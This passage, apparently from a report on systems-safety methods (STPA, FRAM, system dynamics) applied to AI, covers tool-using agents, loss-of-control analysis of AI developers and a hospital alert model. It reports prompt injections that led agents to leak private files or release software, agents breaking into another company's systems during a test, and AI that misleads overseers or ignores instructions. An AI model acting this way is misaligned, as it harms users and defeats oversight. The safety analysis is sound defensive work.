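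With a single tree, the drone succeeded in every run in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the policy steering too little or too much. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, as long as the obstacles do not vary in size.

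Their results do not support that conclusion. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which violates one of their safety constraints and is one of their listed hazards. They counted these runs as successes because the drone did not crash, but in STPA a hazard matters whether or not a loss follows.

Twenty runs are also too few to establish safety. If the true failure rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row:

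0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testing subtasks separately can miss problems in the transition between them. The test starts the drone at a fixed distance from a tree, but in a real mission its speed and position on reaching the tree depend on the navigation phase.

Another drawback of replacing the control structure with a list of phases is that RL-STPA does not prompt analysts to assign the job of enforcing the wind limit it produces. The limit protects people only if someone measures the wind and can keep the drone on the ground or bring it back. An ordinary control structure would show who has that responsibility and what information they receive.

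The experiments identify a weakness that the developers can address. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose 3 million extra training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, so the study does not yet show that analysis followed by retraining makes the policy safer. They also acknowledge that tests can reveal a link between wind and failure without explaining how the network reached its decisions.

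### Agents that use tools

A language model can act as an agent when a program around it lets it call tools, such as a calendar or an email account. The model selects a tool, the program runs it, and the program adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next step. In STPA's terms, the agent is a controller, its tool calls are control actions, and the results are feedback. Analysts can list the calls the model is able to make even if they don't know how it chooses among them.

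An agent's tool calls can be harmful in combination even when each is acceptable on its own. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing text are both ordinary tasks for a coding agent.

Telling the agent to follow a policy may not prevent this. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's tool calls can differ from its stated intentions because nothing forces the two to agree. An attacker may also manipulate the model. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tests and releases software and is given a bug report containing a hidden instruction to release at once. Without an outside check, the decision to release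 depends on the model the instruction is meant to mislead.

Doshi and colleagues therefore want a separate program to check every tool call before it runs, and they use STPA to work out what that program should enforce. They limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because they think it is too difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

### From a loss to an enforceable rule

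Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting but discloses the appointment to colleagues in its notification email. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as designed.

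The analysts identify losses as in ordinary STPA. They then ask what behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. The published example goes straight from losses to behaviour, without a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions. For the email, the reasoning runs:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone learns private information about the user |
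| Unsafe behaviour | The agent includes private information in an email |
| Requirement | Notification emails must contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it |
| Specification | Every email must leave out data that is private from its recipient |

A program cannot check the specification until someone defines "private". Doshi and colleagues treat the details of an event as private from anyone who is not attending it. Information derived from those details must be at least as private, and the user can explicitly confirm how private something is. If readers(*x*) is the set of people who may see some information *x*, the condition for sending *x* to a recipient *r* is:

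*r* ∈ readers(*x*)

If the agent derives *x* from two pieces of information, *a* and *b*, then only people who may see both may see *x*:

readers(*x*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

The user and Bob may both see the details of their meeting, but only the user may see those of the appointment. If the agent derives an email from both events, the permitted readers are:

{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}

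Bob is not in this set, so the program blocks the email. If the agent uses only the details of the meeting, Bob may receive the email. The program's check does not depend on what the appointment is for, whereas a second language model asked to screen emails might not recognise a sensitive title.

The program needs to know where the text of an email came from. Once the agent has listed the calendar, the model's input includes the details of every event, and any of them could influence what it writes. The cautious solution is to block all emails after the agent lists events. But Doshi and colleagues have a second rule that the agent must email every attendee whenever it changes an event, based on the loss that attendees may not hear about changes in time. If the agent has listed the calendar to find a clash, it can't then move Bob's meeting without breaking one of the two rules.

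Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. This would remove the name of the appointment, but the new meeting time would still depend on the appointment, because the appointment is why the agent moved the meeting. On a strict reading, the new time is therefore also private, and the user would have to approve its release.

The researchers sort rules into four groups, according to whether the checking program should block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or refer it to the user. They hope to ask the user only about decisions that could lead to a real loss, because people who receive too many approval requests stop paying attention to them.

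### What the guarantee covers

If the program checks every call correctly, its rules hold even when an attacker manipulates the model or the model makes a mistake. The guarantee covers only the actions and data flows that the rules specify, and it depends on several assumptions about the world outside the program.

The labels have to be correct, because if a calendar tool labelled every appointment "public", the program would apply its rule correctly and still let the email through. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, to require each tool to carry labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. MCP currently offers only minimal, optional labels, and its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. They think a company can probably trust the labels on its own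 tools, but for tools from elsewhere they would limit agents to trusted suppliers or require certification. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the program can ask the user, though this adds another interruption.

The tools also have to do what their descriptions say. The second rule guarantees that the agent makes a call to send an email, but the requirement is that attendees learn of the change. An email sent to an old address satisfies the rule but not the requirement. The rule meets the requirement only if the call results in attendees learning of the change, which is a domain assumption in Jackson's terms.

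Someone must also have anticipated a danger to write a rule against it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) contrasts rules derived from STPA, which require developers to list hazards at the design stage, with its own method of checking proposed actions against the current system state. That method can use newer information, but someone still has to write the policies it enforces. The choice of rules matters too. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* enforces the order and number of an agent's actions, so it can stop a software release that has no approval, but not a permitted call that contains a password. Doshi and colleagues include data-flow rules to address such leaks.

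A fixed analysis may also become out of date while an agent is running. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) describe five levels of agency, ranging from following a fixed rule to creating new control arrangements and objectives during operation. An agent near the top of this scale could gain a tool or delegate work to another agent after the analysts have finished their diagram. Simpler systems can change too. One hazard that Tetteh and colleagues found in their STPA tool was that the principles guiding the language model might change between runs.

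So far, Doshi and colleagues have tested only a formal model of their proposal. They used the Alloy Analyzer, the program that Seater and Jackson used for the radiotherapy log. It quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data when the model lacked the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify people under the rules. The search covered sequences up to a fixed length and took the labels as given. The results show that the rules work together in the model, but a real checking program might have faults or miss some calls.

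The researchers plan to build that program and test it on a wider range of tools. They intend to measure how many risky interactions it covers, how often it interrupts users, and how much useful work it prevents. They have not yet published these results or compared the hazards STPA finds in agents with those found by an ordinary security review.

### STPA in a vehicle standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) includes STPA in its guidance on AI in road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of production road vehicles, and deals mainly with machine learning. It has a chapter on safety analysis and a separate annex entitled "STAMP/STPA example". ISO classes the annex as "informative", so it does not require manufacturers to use STPA.

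The document also has sections on analysing the safety of datasets and on retraining, revalidating and reapproving a model after release. The hospital's committee would face similar questions every quarter, although the document does not apply to hospitals. The document is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

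## STPA for the companies that build and deploy advanced AI

Rules for an agent's tool calls protect people only while someone keeps the rules up to date and can stop the agent if they fail. In a company that develops AI, people and teams do this work, and analysts can treat them as controllers, like the hospital's safety committee. The stakes are higher when a company lets an agent change the company's own software, which may include the systems used to train and test AI models.

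### A developer drawn as a control structure

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analyse a generic company that uses a coding agent on its own codebase. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The analysis covers ordinary software bugs only if they contribute to that state. The researchers draw the system boundary around the company alone and leave harm to the rest of society for a separate analysis.

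| Controller | Controls | Control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Coding agent | Stop the agent; replace its output with that of a more trusted model |
| Software engineer | Coding agent | Stop the agent; give it instructions; change its permissions |
| Coding agent | Codebase | Write code; run commands |

Two groups of people control the agent, which in turn controls the codebase. Either group can stop the agent, so each may assume that the other will, and the researchers list this as a loss scenario. They also describe engineers as a controlled process, but none of the seven actions is a command from the oversight team to an engineer, so an order to stop using an agent would need its own row.

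Carlucci and colleagues had no inside access to a developer, so they worked from legislation and from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and "system cards", which describe individual models. These sources can be specific. For example, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an AI model monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review following within about 30 minutes. Anthropic described a process in which people review roughly 30 summaries a week. The researchers also assumed that the generic company protects its most sensitive resources, restricts where some agents can run, and normally has a person review an agent's code before it enters the codebase. Because they combined details from different companies, their model may not match any real company.

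An earlier STPA of an internal deployment, Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, identified organisational as well as technical causes of harm.

### Jobs without a named owner

Before applying STPA, it helps to know how much of its control structure a company has described. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from a 2015 MIT thesis by C. H. Fleming, analyzes systems that exist only as a plan. Its input is a "concept of operations", a document setting out who will control what, with what information. AI developers do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company documents, California's AI safety law SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice.

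For each control action, they recorded the controller, the controlled process and the feedback, and marked anything that the documents did not specify. The result was a table of 21 rows with 15 controllers, in which they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail, so most of the gaps there concern whether the measures are sufficient, for example whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. There is much less on who sets policy and coordinates the work. Four actions have no named controller:

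| Control action | Feedback described |
|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use of models and produce quarterly summaries | None |
| Pause, restrict or replace a model if confidence in it falls | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | The incident itself |

SB 53 requires both the risk assessment and the incident reports. The reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The companies may well have staff who do these jobs, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they can show only that the public documents do not identify such staff. Still, outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether the person assessing the risk has the necessary information.

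A second gap is that the documents explain what four automatic safeguards enforce, but not who writes and revises their policies. These safeguards are access controls, lists of permitted commands, tests of security-related code, and restricted environments for running agents. If engineers request 50 exceptions to an access policy over a year, a reviewer who considers them one at a time may find each reasonable without noticing that together they remove most of the restriction.

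The researchers also report that a senior safety officer can allow temporary use of a model before its full audit, but they found nobody with the authority to reduce a model's use. Their table does not fully support this, because another row gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment. A narrower version of the finding holds, because the documents do not specify who would pull back a model already in use if confidence in it fell.

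The hospital has a similar gap. Its safety committee can reject a retrained model, but the current model then stays in use. If the current model is also missing high-risk patients, nobody in the control structure has a control action to withdraw it. The analysts would need to add one and decide who could use it between the committee's quarterly decisions.

In the second stage of their STECA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues compare the requirements from the first stage with outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts. They mark each requirement as met, violated or unknown, and treat the unknowns as information that companies should disclose. They do not publish a count of these verdicts, so their published findings concern the documents, and anyone can check them by reading the same material.

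### Stopping an agent too late

The STPA covers six losses, eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues highlight the unsafe control action in which the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced dangerous or harmful output. They trace this action to four general causes, and the last column of the table lists a suggested remedy for each.

| Cause | What happens | Possible remedy |
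|---|---|---|
| Slow procedure | The team recognises the problem but has to wait for a decision | Authority to stop the agent first and seek approval afterwards |
| Late feedback | A warning exists but has not reached the team | Monitoring while the agent is working |
| Too much feedback | The warning is buried among routine reports | Fewer alerts, ranked by severity |
| Damage already spreading | Automated systems have picked up the harmful output | A tested way to reverse the changes |

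One of the researchers' safety constraints is that oversight must be faster than the agent. They write that the delay in detecting and intervening must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. The condition is clearer in terms of time alone:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

Suppose an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, and reviewers see the session 30 minutes after it ends. Seven and a half hours pass before anyone looks at the change. Cutting the decision time from 20 minutes to 5 would save only 15 minutes, while checking the agent's work every half hour would save hours. The generic company also has automatic classifiers that can block some high-risk actions as they happen, so the delay matters for the actions they miss.

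The published tables have some gaps. One of the eight hazards is that the agent works faster than the oversight team can detect problems and intervene, but the researchers do not link this hazard to stopping the agent too late. Someone who followed the links from that hazard would miss the most relevant unsafe control action. The table also has no entry for replacing the agent's output too late, which could be just as harmful as a late stop. Carlucci and colleagues say that they present only part of what a full STPA would produce.

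A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios for the study, and a second instance grouped them into 35 general causes. The researchers say they checked the scenarios, but warn that using a language model may have influenced which possibilities they considered. They describe the result as a set of candidates.

### The delay in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI the following month shows how long detection can take. During a test of their cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took several more days to realise that its agent was responsible. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

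Willison (2026) summarises the dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents. OpenAI contacted the company that day, but did not yet know that its own agents were involved. It began investigating a breach of its internal systems on 19 July and recognised the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and seven days after it ended. Reuters dates the first contact to about 20 July, but the two accounts agree on roughly when OpenAI made the connection.

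In STPA's terms, OpenAI had a wrong process model for at least part of this time. From 16 July it knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but not that the agents were its own. A quick way to stop agents would have been of little use while OpenAI did not know which ones to stop.

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team had already noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The May warning suggests a different problem from the one in July, because people inside the company already had the information. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) plans better monitoring and a more centralised incident response process, which would address both kinds of problem.

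The 30-minute review time that OpenAI published in March applied to internal coding agents. Metz and Stone report that the models in the July test lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. How well a company oversees its agents therefore depends as much on the share it monitors as on how quickly it reviews their activity.

Carlucci and colleagues had described the danger of a late stop a month earlier, but this does little to show that STPA can predict incidents, because "too late" is a prompt in every STPA and would fit many accidents. An analysis would be stronger evidence if it had identified, before July, which tests lacked monitoring and who was meant to respond.

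Investigators using CAST would examine the delay as well as the intrusion. They would ask who received the warning in May, what those people believed about the test environment, and whether they had the authority to halt the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the following week, when OpenAI had still not connected the attack with its agents.

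### Gradual decline without a failure

A company's safeguards can also weaken even when everyone does their job reasonably well. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is designed for this kind of problem. Analysts divide the work into functions and record how each depends on the others. They then ask what could happen if several functions varied at once, each within its normal range.

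Carlucci and colleagues use four main functions: an engineer sets a task, the agent writes code, reviewers and automatic tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for problems. The company's policies shape all four, and its computing infrastructure supports the work. Reviewers make their decision using the engineer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and, if it arrives in time, the monitor's assessment. The researchers identify four ways in which this arrangement could deteriorate:

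| Pattern | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Controls drift together | Exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that seem unproductive, and reviewers face more changes in the same amount of time |
| A new model arrives | The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but its monitors are still set up for the previous model |
| The codebase fills with the agent's work | The agent's code, tests and documentation become the standard for judging its later work |
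| The explanation guides the review | The reviewer reads the agent's account of a change and looks for confirmation instead of judging the code independently |

Drift matters because the safeguards are supposed to back one another up. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, independently of one another. The share that gets past all three is:

0.1³ = 0.001

If pressure to work faster doubles each miss rate to 20%, the share becomes:

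0.2³ = 0.008

Each check has become only twice as likely to miss a harmful change, but eight times as many harmful changes now get through all of them. The true figure could be higher, because the checks may not be independent. For example, a monitor based on a language model may have the same blind spots as the agent.

The third pattern resembles LS-1 in the hospital, where the alert changes the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge the model. In the software company, the agent changes the tests and examples that people later use to judge it. In both cases, good agreement between the system and its records may only reflect the system's influence on those records.

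The researchers have not observed any of the four patterns. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually do their work, but the researchers had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They also had to set aside FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently, because an AI agent's output can vary as much as a person's. The analysis also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. The researchers dropped two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

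A company could look for drift by tracking a few measures over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest the share of agent activity under monitoring, the time from alert to intervention, the number of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They suggest that the company publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

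They do not rank the dangers they found, because there is too little public information about how often problems occur or how serious they would be. They also accept that other analysts might draw the control structure differently and find other hazards. They claim that all three methods produced findings that tests of a model would miss, which is true but an easy standard to meet, since such tests do not examine who maintains an access policy. They did not compare the methods with a conventional security audit or management review, which might have raised many of the same questions.

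### Loss of control as a breakdown in a control loop

"Loss of control" has several meanings in debates about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The EU's code of practice also covers cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition based on STAMP, in which people have lost control when a system they are meant to control operates outside its safety constraints.

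This definition lets analysts look for causes in each part of a control loop. It is also very broad, since the Mars Polar Lander failure would count as a loss of control. People who use the term for a permanent loss of human authority over AI would still need a way to distinguish that from a brief malfunction.

Barrett and colleagues consider a simple loop with a human controller and a process that contains an AI system. They offer a table of prompts for analysts to use when they look for loss scenarios. Each prompt links an unsafe control action to a feature of AI that could help to cause it. The main prompts fall under the parts of the loop:

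| Part of the loop | Examples of AI-specific causes |
|---|---|
| The controller's way of deciding | Staff depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong; they cannot react as fast as the AI acts |
| The controller's process model | Staff misjudge the AI's goals, or think it more or less capable than it is; conditions change and they do not notice |
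| The controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers, or follows only some instructions |
| Commands and feedback | An update takes too long to reach the AI; the AI gives misleading information about its work |

The prompt about relaxing safeguards reflects a common mistake about risk. If a system has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of three years without one is:

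0.9³ ≈ 0.73

Three quiet years are therefore what one would usually see even with a substantial risk, and are a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

The researchers try out the prompts on a fictional case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Staff oversee the agent by checking samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and comparing its flags with information from other sources. They can adjust it, for instance by adding terms it must always flag.

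In one scenario, a new term would produce so many false alarms that the human agents could not keep up. The AI recognises this and does not flag the term. Staff see only that it has ignored an instruction, so they force it to comply, which makes a real threat more likely to go unnoticed. The scenario is useful because analysts might otherwise treat obedience as safe in itself. In another scenario, the AI withholds flags that would identify people because developers have trained it to value privacy. Staff would see missing flags in both cases, but the right response would differ.

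The example also shows the limits of sampling, even when the agent is not misleading anyone. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations contains a threat and staff check a random sample of 1,000. The chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

In 99 samples out of 100, they would see no missed threats and might conclude that the agent was working well. They would need a more targeted sample, or tests with artificial threats, to learn much about how often it misses threats.

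Barrett and colleagues found their prompts straightforward to apply, but they had written both the prompts and the example. They did not compare their results with those of analysts working without the prompts. One of their unsafe control actions is that a controller "believes" the agent is safe and returns it to use. The context should state the actual condition, that the agent still misses threats, rather than the controller's false belief.

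Barrett and colleagues' analysis leaves out several cases that matter to companies developing advanced AI: groups of interacting agents, systems that modify their own training, systems with no single controller, and decisions that people and AI make together. It also excludes malicious people, the stages before a system is in operation, and the managers and regulators above the immediate controller. It does not address how to give an AI the right goals or whether a company should build a more capable system. They leave open whether their approach would work for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. They suggest that if such an AI could not be controlled, trying to draw its control structure might at least show designers that they should not build it.

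Carlucci's team includes some of the management layers that Barrett's team excludes. The two studies are not independent, because Fillingham is an author of both and both teams thank Mylius for his advice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Adoption by developers and regulators

In 2025, Mylius found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify dangers, but no systematic method such as STPA. The frameworks focused on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. A company can use a threshold to decide when a model needs closer oversight, and STPA to help work out who should provide that oversight and what information they need.

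The law gives developers some reasons to do this work. SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice calls for them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither defines loss of control fully enough for consistent oversight, and that current AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose the metrics that would reveal gradual drift. A published framework can show that a company requires human review, but not whether its reviewers have half as much time for each change as they did a year ago.

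STPA is better established in other industries' standards. Besides the example in ISO's guidance on AI in road vehicles, Carlucci and colleagues point to references to STPA in RTCA DO-356A, which covers aircraft security, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers dangers in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction. In March 2025 the engineering association SAE International published J3307, a standard for carrying out STPA in any industry. Carlucci and colleagues write that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard, and they expect it to need new standards alongside existing ones.

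A regulator could require developers to follow a standard such as J3307, but it would still have to decide which losses they must consider. Carlucci and colleagues defined losses from the point of view of the company's executives and other stakeholders, so their list includes revenue, reputation and intellectual property. A company could carry out every step of STPA correctly from such a list and still give little attention to harms to other people.

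## System dynamics: how feedback changes a system over time

A control structure shows who can act and what they know, but not how quickly anything changes. In LS-1, the hospital's analysts worked out that successful treatment would lower a high-risk group's score until the alerts stopped. They did not ask how long that would take, or what would happen once patients in the group began to deteriorate again. System dynamics can help answer such questions. MIT professor Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s to model large real-world systems.

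### Loops, stocks and delays

Modellers often start with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point is a feedback loop. "Feedback" has a broader meaning here than in STPA, where it means only information returning to a controller.

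A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing, so a change adds to itself, as interest does in a savings account. A loop with an odd number is balancing and counteracts the change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. Marais and Leveson point out in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that people may not notice reinforcing growth until it becomes rapid. A backlog of 10 unread reports that doubles every month reaches only 160 after four months, but more than 10,000 after ten.

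The diagram shows directions but not sizes or speeds. To calculate those, modellers use stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as water in a bath, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains:

*S*(*t*) = *S*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (inflow − outflow) d*s*

In each time step, a stock changes by its inflow minus its outflow, so it can keep rising after its inflow has fallen. If engineers receive 50 fault reports a month and close 40, their backlog grows by 10 a month. If the reports fall to 45 a month, the backlog still grows by 5.

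Delays can make a balancing loop overshoot. Marais and Leveson describe a helmsman steering a ship down a narrow channel. The ship responds slowly, so the helmsman may think the rudder has had no effect and turn it further. By the time the ship responds, the correction is too large and carries it towards the other side.

Suppose the ship is 10 metres to the right of the centre line. Each minute, the helmsman moves it back by the distance it was off course one minute earlier. Its positions are then:

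10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, …

A single correction of this size would have put the ship on the centre line if there were no delay. Because of the delay, the helmsman is always correcting an error that has since changed, so the ship swings from side to side indefinitely. Halving the corrections would make the swings die out, and increasing them would make the swings grow.

People find such behaviour hard to predict in their heads, even when the loop is as small as the hospital's. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* that nobody's mental model can fully account for the loops and delays behind social problems, and they want the people affected to help build the causal model.

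### The hospital alert over time

The hospital's loop has four links. A higher risk estimate leads to more alerts, alerts lead to early treatment, early treatment reduces recorded deterioration, and the recorded rate feeds into the next estimate. The loop is balancing because only one link, from treatment to recorded deterioration, is negative.

Let *r* be the model's estimate of the group's risk, and *y* the rate of deterioration that the hospital records during a quarter. Suppose that everyone in the group receives early treatment when the alerts are on and nobody does when they are off. Then *y* is 0.10 if *r* is at least 0.20, and 0.40 otherwise. At the end of each quarter, retraining averages the old estimate with the latest recorded rate:

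new *r* = (*r* + *y*) / 2 = *r* + (*y* − *r*) / 2

The second form shows *r* as a stock that moves halfway to the recorded rate each quarter. It starts at 0.40, the true untreated risk.

| Quarter | Estimated risk | Alerts | Recorded deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | On | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | On | 10% |
| 3 | 0.175 | Off | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2875 | On | 10% |
| 5 | 0.194 | Off | 40% |
| 6 | 0.297 | On | 10% |

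The alerts stop in the third quarter, and patients deteriorate at the untreated rate. Those outcomes raise the estimate enough to restore the alerts, which then lower it again. To find where this leads, let *h* be the estimate in a quarter with alerts and *l* the estimate in a quarter without them. In a settled cycle, each produces the other:

*l* = (*h* + 0.10) / 2  and  *h* = (*l* + 0.40) / 2

The solution is *h* = 0.30 and *l* = 0.20. The lower value approaches the threshold from below without reaching it, so the alerts are off every other quarter. Average deterioration tends to 25%, compared with 10% if the alerts were always on and 40% if there were none. In a real hospital, chance variation would sometimes lift the lower estimate just above 0.20, and the alerts would then stay on for one more quarter.

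The safety committee could easily miss this. In the settled cycle, the model predicts 30% when the recorded rate is 10%, and 20% when it is 40%, so it is wrong by 20 percentage points every quarter. Over a year, however, the predicted and recorded rates both average 25%, so an annual report would show perfect agreement.

Lowering the threshold to 0.15 helps, but does not remove the cycle. The estimate settles into a repeating series of about 0.271, 0.186 and 0.143. The alerts are off one quarter in three, and average deterioration is:

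(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.20

If the threshold were 0.10 or less, the alerts would never stop, because the estimate cannot fall below 0.10. But the ward would receive alerts for every group with an estimated risk of 10% or more, and many of those patients might not need treatment (H-2).

Giving new records less weight delays the end of the alerts but does not prevent it, though it may seem more cautious. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 again and each retraining closes only a tenth of the gap instead of half. The alerts then last until the twelfth quarter, long enough for everyone to conclude that the system works. After that, the estimate stays between 0.19 and 0.22. Over a long period, the average recorded rate must equal the average estimate, because otherwise the estimate would keep drifting. Average deterioration therefore still ends up between 19% and 22%.

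A better repair is to add the benefit of treatment back to the recorded rate before retraining. If *f* is the share of the group that received early treatment and *e* is the estimated reduction in risk, the update becomes:

new *r* = (*r* + *y* + *e* × *f*) / 2

With *e* = 0.30 and everyone treated, the new estimate is (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40. The estimate therefore stays at 0.40, the alerts stay on, and deterioration stays at 10%. The estimated benefit, *e*, can be quite inaccurate without turning the alerts off, because *r* tends to 0.10 + *e* and the alerts stay on as long as *e* is at least 0.10. However, if *e* is too high for another group, patients in that group will receive treatment they do not need.

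The repair replaces the false assumption that recorded outcomes show untreated risk, and it gives the committee the estimate that R-1 requires. The hospital would still have to find *e*. It could compare quarters with and without alerts, but by then patients would already have gone without treatment. Records from before the hospital introduced the alert would be a better source if patients and care had not changed much since.

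### How success erodes safety effort

Managers can repeat the error in the hospital's model by taking a low accident rate as a sign of low risk when it results from their precautions. Marais and Leveson call this pattern complacency. After a series of accidents, an organisation inspects more closely and trains its staff better, and the accident rate falls. The precautions then start to look excessive, and budget pressure adds to the case for cutting them. Cutting them raises the risk, but accidents are rare enough that the rate may stay low for years. The cuts therefore seem harmless, which encourages more of them.

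NASA is the main example. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, the agency set up one of the best safety programmes of its time. Nearly two decades later, the commission on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* described a "Silent Safety Program" that had lost some of its effectiveness. NASA had come to regard shuttle flights as routine. It reorganised its safety offices after that accident, but many of the same weaknesses were evident after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

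Marais and Leveson recommend setting the level of oversight by monitoring risk rather than the accident rate. For the hospital, this means using untreated risk instead of recorded deterioration. This is harder for an organisation, because nobody can directly observe the chance of a future accident.

Complacency is one of several recurring patterns that Marais and Leveson call safety archetypes. They intend the archetypes as a starting point for modellers, who otherwise spend a lot of time working out which variables matter.

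| Archetype | How safety suffers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging understanding | Technology advances faster than engineers learn about its dangers | Software whose behaviour nobody can predict in all circumstances |
| Reduced awareness | Staff see so few errors that they become less alert | Engineers rely on a backup valve and do not check the wiring of its indicator |
| Side effects of a fix | The remedy makes the original problem worse | Managers write stricter procedures, and skilled maintenance workers leave |
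| Fixing symptoms | A quick remedy removes the pressure to find the cause | An airline improves its rudder procedures but still rushes its mechanics |
| Eroding goals | The organisation gradually accepts less safety | Managers repeatedly postpone the deadline for an improvement |

The number of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of safety. If a company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents, some will hide incidents, and the falling total will look like progress. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. It fell to a sixth of that level when the agency withdrew the immunity. Most of the change was probably in pilots' willingness to report, since the actual danger is unlikely to have risen and fallen so sharply.

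The second archetype leads to a more debatable conclusion, that very safe systems may need to tolerate some errors and incidents to keep people alert. Marais and Leveson cite the safety researcher René Amalberti for this argument. It applies to systems with fewer than one disaster in 10 million events, so an organisation with an ordinary accident rate can't use it to justify leaving known faults in place.

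*Archetypes for organizational safety* (Marais, Saleh and Leveson, 2006) later set out six archetypes, again with examples from NASA and industry. The archetypes can help modellers decide which loops to look for, but modellers need numbers and a simulation to work out which loop is strongest in a particular organisation and how soon it will cause trouble.

### A model of NASA's safety authority

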